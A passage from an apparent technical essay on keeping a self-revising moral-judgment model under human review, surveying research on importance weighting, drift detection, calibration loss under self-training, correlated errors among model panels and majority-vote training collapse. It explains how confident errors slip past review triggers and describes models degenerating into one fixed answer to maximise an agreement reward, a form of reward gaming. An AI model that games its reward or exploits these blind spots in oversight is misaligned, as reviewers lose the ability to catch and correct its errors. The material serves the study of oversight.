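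$$L_T(h) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{Q_t}{p_t}\,\ell\big(h(x_t), y_t\big),$$

where $Q_t$ is 1 if people labelled case $t$ and 0 if they did not, and $\ell$ is the penalty for answering $h(x_t)$ when the right answer is $y_t$. The weights cancel the effect of selection, so on average this estimate equals the true error $L(h)$.

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the estimate also converges. Take any distribution of cases and any finite set $H$ of hypotheses, and suppose $p_t$ never falls below some positive minimum $p_{\min}$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis in $H$ satisfies

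$$|L_T(h) - L(h)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, so the learner eventually finds the best hypothesis in the set. Statisticians call this consistency, and the learner in the four-group example lacks it. With importance weighting, the learner eventually selects cases from group 2, and their weights are large enough to move the threshold.

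Weighting increases variance, because a few heavily weighted cases can change the estimate substantially. The bound contains $1/p_{\min}$, and in the worst case the learner needs $2/p_{\min}^2$ times as many labels as it would with random selection. If $p_{\min}$ is 1%, that is 20,000 times as many. Beygelzimer and colleagues reduce the variance by setting $p_t$ according to how widely the plausible hypotheses disagree about a case. They prove that this never does much worse than random selection, and in their experiments their methods needed substantially fewer labels.

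A random sample of confident cases can miss a narrow domain, as the previous section showed, and weighting makes the estimate swing as well. Suppose each of the 35,000 confident cases in that example has a 1% chance of review, and the model is wrong about a domain of 50 of them. At any given version, none of the 50 reach a person 61% of the time, and the estimate of errors there is zero. When one does get through it counts as 100 errors, twice as many as exist. The estimate is right on average and badly wrong at any single version. If the error persists for five versions, though, the chance of missing it every time falls to 8%. (Random audits apply the same principle to checking a model instead of training it.)

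Dasgupta and Hsu propose a third repair, which samples cases at random from clusters of similar ones. The learner splits a cluster when its labels are mixed and mostly stops sampling from it once they agree. One advantage for ethics is that the human verdicts on a uniform cluster remain valid when the model changes, so a later version that excuses deceptive doctors would contradict verdicts already recorded.

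Their method can waste labels on controversies. Suppose cluster A has 5% minority labels and cluster B has 50%. The learner samples B ten times as often. If B stays evenly split however finely it is divided, most of those labels are wasted, while dividing A further might have removed its errors entirely. A moral domain with a small pocket of mistakes would be like cluster A.

### Searching for confident errors

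Giving every case some chance of review guarantees that confident errors turn up eventually. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016) looked for a faster way in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*. They call an error that a model makes with low confidence a known unknown, and one that it makes with high confidence an unknown unknown. In their example, a classifier learns from pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Because colour separates the two animals perfectly in those pictures, the classifier relies on it and then confidently labels a white dog as a cat.

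The search first sorts the confident cases into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description. It then draws one case from each group and asks a person for the right answer. After that, it repeatedly draws from the group with the highest score, which combines the errors found there so far (exploitation) with a bonus for groups it has rarely tried (exploration). As a group runs out of cases, the search gives its older results less weight.

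Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the search on movie reviews, product reviews and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. In the picture test, the classifier's training data included only black dogs and cats that were not black. The search could get the true labels for 20% of the pictures that the classifier had labeled as cats with more than 65% confidence. It soon concentrated on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and mostly skipped a group of white cats. It did better than selecting at random or starting with the least certain of these confident cases.

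As Lakkaraju and colleagues point out, an algorithm can do better than blind search only if the errors lie close together and the available features can tell them apart from correct cases. If a model has gone wrong specifically about doctors who deceive patients, its errors would probably meet both conditions, since they share a subject. But drift could also make a model slightly more lenient towards kind motives everywhere, changing a few verdicts in each of a hundred domains. A search by subject would then find no group worth returning to, although a search by motive might.

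A more immediate problem is that checking 20% of 35,000 confident cases would take 7,000 reviews, fourteen times what the reviewers in the earlier example can manage. Checking fewer would still help if the errors were concentrated enough. Another option is to ignore confidence and choose the cases that least resemble those already labelled. That strategy found 55% of the hate speech against the missing groups in Silcock and Löwe's test, although a similar one did no better than random selection.

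### What an alarm without human verdicts cannot detect

Banks and payment companies often learn whether a decision was right only months or years later, so they want alarms that work without right answers. Research on such alarms distinguishes two kinds of change. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, start from the joint probability of a case $x$ and its right answer $y$:

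$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x).$$

In virtual drift, the mix of cases, $P(x)$, changes while the right answer to each case stays the same, as when a moral model starts receiving more questions about euthanasia. In real drift, $P(y \mid x)$ changes while the mix of cases stays the same, as when people come to condemn something they used to accept. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer's (2023) survey, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, uses the same two terms.

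An alarm that doesn't use the right answers can detect virtual drift, or virtual and real drift together, but it cannot detect real drift that occurs alone. A fixed model computes its answer and its confidence from the case $x$, so any statistic based on them is a function of $x$. If the distribution of $x$ stays the same, so does the distribution of every such statistic, however much the right answers have changed.

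*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this limit on 1.37 million loans made between 2008 and 2018. Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans to predict defaults, then tracked four measures over the later years: the spread of the model's scores, the borrowers' features, the uncertainty of the predictions and their confidence. To simulate real drift, Solozobov flipped the recorded outcome of 3% of the loans in 2009, rising to 25% from 2013, and changed nothing else. The flips did not change any of the four measures at all in any year.

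The four measures could not have responded differently, because none of them uses the outcomes. Solozobov therefore calls the result a structural verification. It confirms the mathematics but adds no independent evidence. In another condition, adding noise to the borrowers' features moved the feature measure by up to 1.84, and companies commonly treat a value of 0.2 as a warning. Without any tampering, all four measures were above their alarm levels from 2012 onwards because the borrowers themselves had changed. The same system could therefore sound an alarm constantly and still be unable to detect a change in the right answers.

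Solozobov also cites *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) in support of this limit, but that note proves a different result, about a monitor that does use the right answers. The monitor raises no alarm when the cases shift drastically but their relation to the answers stays the same. The model's predictions remain valid throughout, so the missed change is harmless.

Some researchers have tried to get around the limit. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) proposes tracking real drift indirectly, which can work only if the cases change along with the right answers. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) describes detectors that monitor a model's outputs instead of right answers, and warns that they are prone to false alarms because noise is hard to distinguish from real change. Its own method uses labels only to check an alarm, so it needs fewer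 labels but cannot catch drift that doesn't trigger an alarm first.

### When the model changes instead of the world

This literature studies fixed models in a changing world. Solozobov's model, for example, was trained on loans from 2008 and never updated. In a revision loop, the change is mostly in the model. Its grade for the doctor's lie falls, while people's verdict on the lie probably stays the same. Because the outputs depend on the model version as well as the case, they can change even when the cases do not. The limit on monitoring without labels therefore does not prevent developers from detecting this kind of drift by comparing versions.

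Outputs alone still cannot show whether the change was right. Two worlds could have the same cases and the same outputs from every version, and differ only in people's verdicts on the doctor's lie. People who consider the lie carefully condemn it in the first world and accept it in the second. Anything computed from the cases and outputs, including confidence, self-criticism and agreement among sister models, would be the same in both worlds, yet the model has become worse in the first and better in the second. A person could read the model's reasons and find them convincing, but that would be a human verdict.

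A self-revising model can also face real drift in the original sense. If the loop runs for years, people may change their minds about deceiving patients while the model's verdict stays the same. Comparing versions of the model would then show no change, even though its verdict no longer matched human judgment.

Detecting such a gap may not take many human verdicts. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that groups recent cases by similarity and has experts label a sample from every group, at most 1% of the cases. A second model, the inspector, learns from those labels, and the method raises an alarm when the inspector disagrees with the main model more often than before. On data from the telecommunications company Ericsson, the method needed 99% fewer labels than the best earlier one, and its alarms were more precise.

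One per cent of 50,000 cases is 500, the number of reviews available in the earlier example. The inspector would have to learn only from people and stay outside the revision loop, or it could drift along with the model it checks. Its task would also be harder than spotting faults in network equipment. An inspector trained on 500 moral verdicts would make many mistakes, which could hide small amounts of drift.

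## Experiments on whether confidence and disagreement still signal error

Theory shows that confident errors can escape review. How many escape in practice depends on how well a model's confidence, or disagreement among several models, tracks its mistakes. Researchers have almost always tested both signals on questions with an answer key, such as trivia and exam questions.

### Confidence on unfamiliar cases

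Developers can correct a model's confidence by temperature scaling, which means dividing the model's score for each possible answer by one number, the temperature, before converting the scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no verdict with probability $p$, this divides the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by the temperature, so a temperature of 2 lowers a confidence of 90% to 75%. Developers choose the temperature that makes confidence best match accuracy on a set of labelled cases.

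A temperature that suits those cases may not suit others. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this on images, text and advertising data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. As distortion increased, every method became less accurate and its confidence matched its accuracy less well. Temperature scaling worked on undistorted photographs but did much worse on badly distorted ones. Ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starting points, did best as distortion increased, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Networks trained to read handwritten digits mostly stayed confident even on images that contained no digits, where every answer was wrong.

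Today's language models are far larger than those networks but have the same basic problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy was 79%. In one set, only the difficulty varied. Given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, the models guessed the age at which the person would die and estimated the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of 20 years, their estimates averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. For a margin of one year, their estimates averaged 34.2%, and the true probability was 9.6%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but by far too little. Stated confidence matched true probability much more closely in reasoning models, with a correlation of 0.94, than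 in the others, with 0.48. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may be better still.

For the low-confidence trigger, what matters most is how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) suggests that the ranking of answers holds up better than any fixed threshold when the subject changes. The study used a component trained to predict whether a language model's answer is right. Of the answers that scored above its threshold, 95% were right on familiar datasets and 88% on new ones. The drop was partly because the new questions were harder; overall accuracy fell from 81% to 65%.

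The ranking of answers by confidence can also get worse. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested a model that picked out names in financial texts. Its output probabilities ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 84% of the time on familiar texts, but only 66% of the time on news and 63% on tweets. Agreement among repeated samples was a fairly accurate guide at low and middle levels of confidence. At the highest level, the relationship reversed on both news and tweets, because the model could keep giving the same wrong answer. The unanimous errors that Wang found in answers about company filings were of this kind. If only disagreement triggers a review, nobody will review a moral domain where the model always gives the same answer.

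Changing a model can make its confidence less reliable even when the cases stay the same. *Continual Calibration* (2026) used models' probabilities to build sets of answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of sets that included the right answer fell from 87% to 34% after one round of training on an unrelated task, while accuracy changed by only two points. In a related test, recalibrating with 1,000 fresh labels per task kept the loss to about one point. But a self-revising model changes at every version, and 1,000 labels for even one domain is twice the 500 reviews per version assumed earlier.

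### What five rounds of self-training did to confidence

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) studied confidence in a loop much like the one a self-revising model would go through. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answered the same 3,000 trivia questions, then trained on its own answers, right or wrong. They repeated the experiment with three random seeds and tested each version of the model on 600 multiple-choice exam questions outside the training pool.

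| Measure | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 600 test questions | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| How often a right answer has more confidence than a wrong one | 71.1% | 70.4% |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth of test questions | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| Entropy of the model's own training answers | 0.293 | 0.117 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and it is zero when one word has all the probability. Entropy fell by 60% between the first set of training answers and the fifth, so the model's confidence in what it wrote increased a lot while its knowledge stayed about the same.

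The first two rows suggest that little else changed, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen nothing wrong. But among the 120 questions in the most confident fifth, errors rose from 16 to an average of 24, and a low-confidence trigger would never send those questions to a reviewer.

The change in overall confidence was harder to see because the model was badly overconfident from the start, averaging 96% confidence. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it first, using a temperature of about 10, and measured the change from there. After five rounds, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points.

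That is a modest effect in one small model, and the loop contained no critique or filtering. A choice between "wrong" and "permissible" has the same form as a multiple-choice answer, so confidence in moral verdicts could plausibly sharpen in the same way. This experiment cannot show whether the moral verdicts a model is most confident in would also agree less with people's judgments.

### Why the model became surer without new evidence

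A model does not have to become surer of its answers just because it trains on them. Suppose it gives "wrong" a probability of 73% on some case and "permissible" 27%, and draws its training verdicts at exactly those rates. Training on "wrong" raises the log-odds in proportion to 0.27, the distance left to certainty. Training on "permissible" lowers them in proportion to 0.73. The rarer verdict pushes harder, and on average the two cancel:

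$$0.73 \times 0.27 - 0.27 \times 0.73 = 0.$$

The same holds for any number of possible answers $y$. If $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$, the average push on the parameters is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Individual training steps still move the model at random, but they have no common direction. The steady sharpening must therefore come from the loop departing from this ideal, and Sumit and colleagues identified two ways it does.

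One was truncated sampling, a common setting that limits each word choice to the most likely candidates, here those that together make up 95% of the probability. When a single word reaches 95%, the model always picks it. This happened for 73% of the words in the starting model's answers and 90% by the end. Under truncation, a more confident model therefore produces less varied training data, which makes the next version even more confident.

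The other was that the model trained twice on the one answer it wrote to each question, which pulled it towards that answer instead of the whole range it might have given.

Removing either cause slowed the sharpening. The ordinary loop kept 79.5% of its entropy per round. Without truncation it kept 85.6%, and with one training pass per answer it kept 94.4%. Training twice on half the answers, which takes the same number of steps as one pass over all of them, kept only 88.1%, so shorter training doesn't fully explain the single pass's effect. With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 in the first set of answers and 0.296 in the fifth. This result comes from a single run, but it matches the derivation's prediction.

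A revision loop would usually depart further from the ideal, because it keeps the verdict that scores best instead of drawing one at random. In the 73% case, only "wrong" would enter the training data, so every step would push the model toward that verdict. Training on a model's majority vote, which has been tested in separate experiments, works the same way. In one run, Sumit and colleagues trained a model on only the half of the answers about which it was most confident. Its confidence ended 4.6 points too high, compared with 0.3 points too low after training on a random half. A developer who filters pseudo-labels by confidence to remove mistakes may therefore also remove the doubts that reviewers depend on.

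### How a doubtful verdict leaves the review queue

As an illustration, suppose that the log-odds of every verdict grow by a factor of 1.25 per round. This factor is 1/0.8, based on the ordinary loop keeping about 0.8 of its entropy per round, although entropy and log-odds are different quantities. The real growth is probably slower, since the gap between confidence and accuracy on the test questions grew by only five points in five rounds.

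Version 0 judges with 73% confidence that a doctor is wrong not to mention a rare side effect to an anxious patient. With $\tau$ at 80%, the case is queued for review. The log-odds are $\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.99. They rise to 1.24 (78%) after one round and 1.55 (83%) after two, so the case leaves the queue even though nobody has reviewed it and the model has received no new information about it. The version-difference trigger does not fire because no step exceeds five percentage points. After five rounds, every verdict that started above about 61% has left the queue.

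The earlier derivation still holds, because multiplying log-odds by 1.25 can never turn "wrong" into "permissible". But sharpening hides mistakes that the model made from the start and was unsure about. If version 0 was well calibrated, people would reject 27% of the verdicts it held with 73% confidence. Those mistakes were due for review until sharpening raised the model's confidence in them and took them out of review.

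A review queue with a fixed number of places is less vulnerable to changes in confidence. If reviewers always take the 500 least certain cases, uniform sharpening doesn't affect which cases they see, because the order stays the same. Only a change in the order can make the queue less effective, such as the change that put more errors among the most confident test answers.

### Restoring confidence without new labels

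One number describes most of the change in overall confidence, so adjusting a single temperature can undo most of it. In each round, Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that returned the model's average entropy on the test questions to that of the calibrated starting model. Only the initial calibration requires labels.

The measure of success was calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. After five ordinary rounds, it was 9.0 points with either the original or the adjusted temperature, so there was little to correct yet. The adjustment helped more where confidence had shifted further. In a larger 8B model trained only on the datasets' reference answers, it cut the error from 24.7 points to 5.7, about as low as refitting the temperature on labels (5.9).

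The adjustment divides all log-odds by the same number, so for a yes-or-no verdict it cannot change how the cases rank by confidence. With four possible answers the order can shift a little, but after ordinary self-training the adjustment did not improve it. The additional errors therefore remained among the surest answers.

Changes to the training did improve the ranking. With focal loss, a training rule that gives less weight to words the model already predicts confidently, accuracy on the most confident fifth ended at 90.8%, higher than at the start. Training on two untruncated answers per question brought it to 88.3%. Both methods left the model underconfident, but the label-free temperature corrected most of that. This kind of sharpening looks fairly easy to prevent, at least on trivia, although the experiment could not rule out that focal loss helped simply by making the model train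 less.

Entropy matching also assumes that the model should be as unsure on average as it was at the start, so a model that had really learned something would lose justified confidence. The method cannot detect a change of verdict because it uses only the spread of the probabilities. If a model reversed its verdicts on all deceptive doctors and stayed equally sure of them, the method would choose the same temperature.

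### When a model reviews its own answers

Confidence can also become a less reliable guide to accuracy during the critique step, before any training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer exam questions in 57 subjects, then criticise and revise their answers over several rounds. Calibration error tended to rise, and high-confidence answers were less accurate in the fifth round than in the first.

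Writing out the reasoning tended to lower the calibration error, particularly in Llama 2, the weaker model. Training on examples of self-correction improved calibration in Llama 2 but worsened it in the other model, a version of Llama trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1. In the detailed results, calibrating once after the last round gave the lowest error, although the abstract favours calibrating in every round. The benefit of calibrating only before the first round did not last. A threshold chosen for version 0 could therefore become outdated after a few rounds of self-criticism, even if nobody changes the model's parameters.

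One possible reason is that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models questions, each with one of its four possible answers. They presented the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked how likely it was to be right. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on the measure. In GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points.

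The models had not chosen most of these answers, since the researchers presented all four options in turn. Only one of the four could be right, so the confidences should have added up to 100%. They totaled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user.

Raising the review threshold would not fully correct this bias, because it is uneven. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when a user gave them but up to 60% when they appeared as the model's own. A critique step that asks a model to check "its" verdict on the deceptive doctor could therefore miss a doubt that the model would express if the same verdict came from someone else. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is, which improved calibration without retraining. They tested only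 questions with objective answers and leave open whether the bias extends to more subjective ones.

Models do not always become more confident as they elaborate on their own answers. In *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, Harshavardhan (2026) asked three models questions and then requested four elaborations of each answer without challenging it. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average confidence fell by 3.2 points overall, and from about 87% to 78% on open-ended questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed by less than one point on average. The open-ended questions were the closest to ethics because they included evaluative topics, but there were only five per model. Studies of released models have since measured confidence on moral dilemmas directly, and other work examines uncertainty in models that narrow training has made broadly misaligned.

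### When several models agree

A committee of models could reveal errors that a single model makes confidently, but only if its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 sentence pairs. The models decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as right. The test is more relevant to moral verdicts than most because the standard in both is agreement with people.

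Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models were correlated, then converted the average correlation $\bar{\phi}$ into an effective number of independent votes. For $k$ models, this is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

Nine models with an average correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above about 2.6. By the same formula, ten human annotators provided the equivalent of 5.8 independent votes.

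All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The models all gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Shared errors are a concern even in settled domains, since the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Having the models reason in writing before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

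Disagreement still predicted error. The panel's majority was wrong on 36.9% of the pairs where any model dissented, four times the rate on unanimous pairs. Sending all the disputed pairs to human reviewers would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but 681 of the 1,000 pairs were disputed. A developer whose reviewers can check only 1% of cases would still have to choose which disputed ones to send them.

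Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can be even more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. The models averaged 92% accuracy on a general test, with an error correlation of 0.56. On safety preferences, which are closer to ethics, accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60, so three models from three companies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

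Two copies of one model, trained identically except for the random seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in the same open-weight group. Adding the second copy counted as adding only 0.11 of an independent judge. Sister models in a revision loop would resemble these copies. Successive versions could be even more alike, since each learns from the previous version's verdicts, though this experiment did not test them. Agreement among such models about the deceptive doctor would therefore be weak evidence that people agree too.

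Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more independent. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges on the general test, and adding five small open models raised this to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the best three models, 91.5% against 93.3%. But a dissenting model can still help choose cases to review, even if it is often wrong, as long as reviewers have time for the false alarms. An older model kept outside the loop might serve this purpose.

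Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation can drop while majority decisions become less reliable. They therefore recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find out which judges fail together, and on what, before relying on their votes.

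## Experiments in which models trained on their own answers become consistently wrong

In Sumit and colleagues' loop, a model trained on its own answers, right or wrong, and its accuracy hardly changed over five rounds. Developers who want a model to improve usually add a selection step so that it learns from its better answers. When they have no answer key, they most often use majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and training treats the most common answer as correct. In mathematics, this can raise accuracy as fast as training on known correct answers. If the training continues long enough, accuracy often collapses while the model's answers to the same question increasingly agree.

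### How majority-vote training works

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) applies the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics. At each step, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a program finds the most common final answer to each problem. Solutions that end in that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Training then makes the rewarded solutions slightly more likely, and the updated model moves on to the next 16 problems.

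Suppose 14 of the 32 solutions to a problem give the answer 12, ten give 15, and the rest give various other answers. The 14 solutions earn the reward even if the right answer is 15, so the model becomes a little more likely to answer 12 next time.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training optimised the reward fully, the new probability $p'$ would satisfy

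$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

A real training step covers only part of that distance, but every step goes in the same direction. Under plain self-training, the pushes towards and away from an answer cancel on average, whereas here they are all towards the majority answer. As long as the majority answer stays the same, $p$ approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

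When a model's most common answer is wrong, collecting more votes makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that come from drawing too few answers from errors that come from the model's real preference. The analysis assumes two possible answers, such as "wrong" and "permissible". If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a majority vote of three answers is right 35% of the time, and a vote of 101 answers is right about 2% of the time. Without outside supervision, it is generally impossible to tell a wrong majority from a correct one, because both look equally decisive.

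### Accuracy rises, then collapses

Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three collections of problems and tested it on competition problems it had not seen. With two of the collections, its best accuracy matched that of a model trained on true answers. With each of the three, its best version was roughly twice as accurate as the untrained model.

The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers, and it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the level eventually reached with true answers. It then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Training on one of the other two collections led to a similar collapse when the model went through it more than twice.

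The reason is simple. The reward depends only on whether answers agree, so a model that gives one fixed answer to every question earns the maximum. Learning to do that is easier than learning mathematics. A moral model could do the same by answering "permissible" to every case. (Shafayat and colleagues note that a small set of problems with known answers would show when to stop training.)

For a self-revising model, the effect of this training on confidence matters as much as its effect on accuracy. If the low-confidence trigger measures confidence by agreement among samples, training on answers chosen by vote directly raises that measure. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, compared training on voted answers with training on true answers, using one year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agreement rose much faster with voted answers, and once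 it reached its ceiling, accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The model reached 22% accuracy with voted answers and 63% with true answers. Both versions were trained on the test problems, so memorised answers may account for part of that gap.

He and colleagues tested whether other rewards avoid the problem. They trained a small Qwen model on the DAPO problems, comparing majority voting with four rewards based on the model's output probabilities. All five rewards raised accuracy and then lowered it, but they failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution led to very short solutions, because every additional word lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade. They then tuned the training settings thoroughly, but even the most stable combination collapsed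 after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems.

They regard this as a fundamental limit, but the starting model makes a big difference. One small Qwen model was giving almost no correct rewards by step 200. A related model that had first learned from worked examples of reasoning was still giving more than 80% correct rewards when the run ended. The run doesn't show whether the second model would have collapsed later.

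### Why wrong votes can still teach a model something

If voting only strengthens what a model already believes, the early gains are puzzling. One explanation is that wrong answers often differ from one another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer is 15, the majority answer is 12, and most of the other answers are neither. Training wrongly rewards the 12s and wrongly withholds a reward from the 15s, but correctly withholds one from the rest.

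A choice between "wrong" and "permissible" has no such protection. If the majority is mistaken, training rewards every mistaken verdict and no correct one, so the share of incorrect rewards equals the share of incorrect labels. Grades on a seven-point scale would be partly protected.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers a second explanation. Each training step adds up the gradients from a batch of problems. Less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem comes from that problem's own gradient, and most comes from the other problems. In one batch, the majority vote was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined update improved the model's expected accuracy on 82% of them. The gradients from right votes shared a direction and added up, while those from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and cancelled out.

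The share of wrong labels therefore matters less than whether the errors resemble each other. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong labels, $s_e$ and $s_g$ the typical sizes of the pushes due to errors and to true answers, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ how closely each kind of push aligns from one problem to another. With a large batch, the sideways part of the update, relative to the update that true answers would give, approaches

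$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}.$$

The sideways part vanishes when the errors have nothing in common ($\rho_e = 0$), however many labels are wrong, but no batch is large enough to remove it when the errors share a direction. Wilson and colleagues checked this by corrupting the true rewards. The update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the rewards at random, but lost it when they flipped the same share by a common rule based on solution length.

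They expect voting to fail on widely held misconceptions, and moral errors may often be of that kind. In the deceptive doctor example, every version rates arguments from kindness slightly too highly. The same bias would affect thousands of cases about white lies, broken promises and flattering references, so the errors would add up. Results in mathematics may therefore make self-training look safer than it would be in ethics. Even in mathematics, the equivalence held only for single updates, and training on true answers still gave better final results.

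### Why collapse takes many problems

The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on samples of different sizes. It remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a simple model. Each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds of one of them for problem $i$ are

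$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v,$$

where $u_i$ belongs to that problem alone, $v$ is shared by all of them and $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared part. With $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives a push from every problem. When $N$ is large, the problems settle on their own answers slowly, and a small chance leaning in $v$ has time to grow until it drags them all to the same answer. In ethics, $v$ could be a general leaning towards leniency.

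In Ding's model, a problem resists the shared push once confidence in its answer exceeds about 79%. By Ding's formula, a collection of problems that starts at 73% confidence must be eight to nine times as large as one that starts at 62% before it collapses. High starting confidence doesn't guarantee that a real network will avoid collapse, though, because training changes how strongly the problems affect each other. In a small neural network that Ding trained, removing the shared direction prevented collapse.

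If this theory is right, a moral model that starts out sure of most of its verdicts is unlikely to end up giving the same answer to everything. It could still become wrong about some cases while staying right about the rest.

### Losses that average scores hide

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for smaller failures by following each problem through training. Across three models, 21.6% of problems degraded, meaning a model had been able to solve them but became less accurate. Only 0.7% were problems that a model had previously failed and learned to solve. The weakest model, a small Llama, degraded on 53.8% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard math test, and learned to solve 0.2%. Even so, its average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

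The average could rise because the model became more reliable on problems it already solved sometimes. Such gains do not count as learning here, so the ratio of 31 losses to one gain makes the method look worse than it is. A developer would still want to know that more than half the problems had got worse, which the average score did not show. Stronger models lost much less. Qwen3-4B degraded on 0.8% of the same problems and learned 0.4%.

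Lin and colleagues also tracked how many problems had a different majority answer from one step to the next. This is in effect a version-difference trigger applied to a total. The flip rate rose early in training, then fell as the model settled on its answers. For the Llama model, the right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% once it had fallen. A developer who started monitoring then would have seen a stable model.

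This fits the earlier derivation that a verdict can flip only by passing through a period of doubt or making a visible jump. Reviewers could have caught these problems, but only in roughly the first third of training. The early signal was useful even without reviewers. When Lin and colleagues weakened or skipped updates on problems whose majority answer had been unstable, and gave minority answers a small reward, the share of degraded problems in the Llama model fell from 60.2% to 28.0%.

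A model that starts out wrong on a problem can stay wrong throughout training without any such warning. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model only on 32 problems for which most of its answers were wrong. After 100 steps, most of its answers to every problem were still wrong, and agreement among them was climbing towards its maximum. Accuracy on two separate sets of competition problems rose, so those test scores alone would have suggested that the training had worked. In another experiment, they trained the model on single problems with an entropy reward. In 22 of 25 cases, it became surer of the answer it already preferred. In two of the other three, its preferred answer changed from wrong to right, and in the third it changed from right to wrong.

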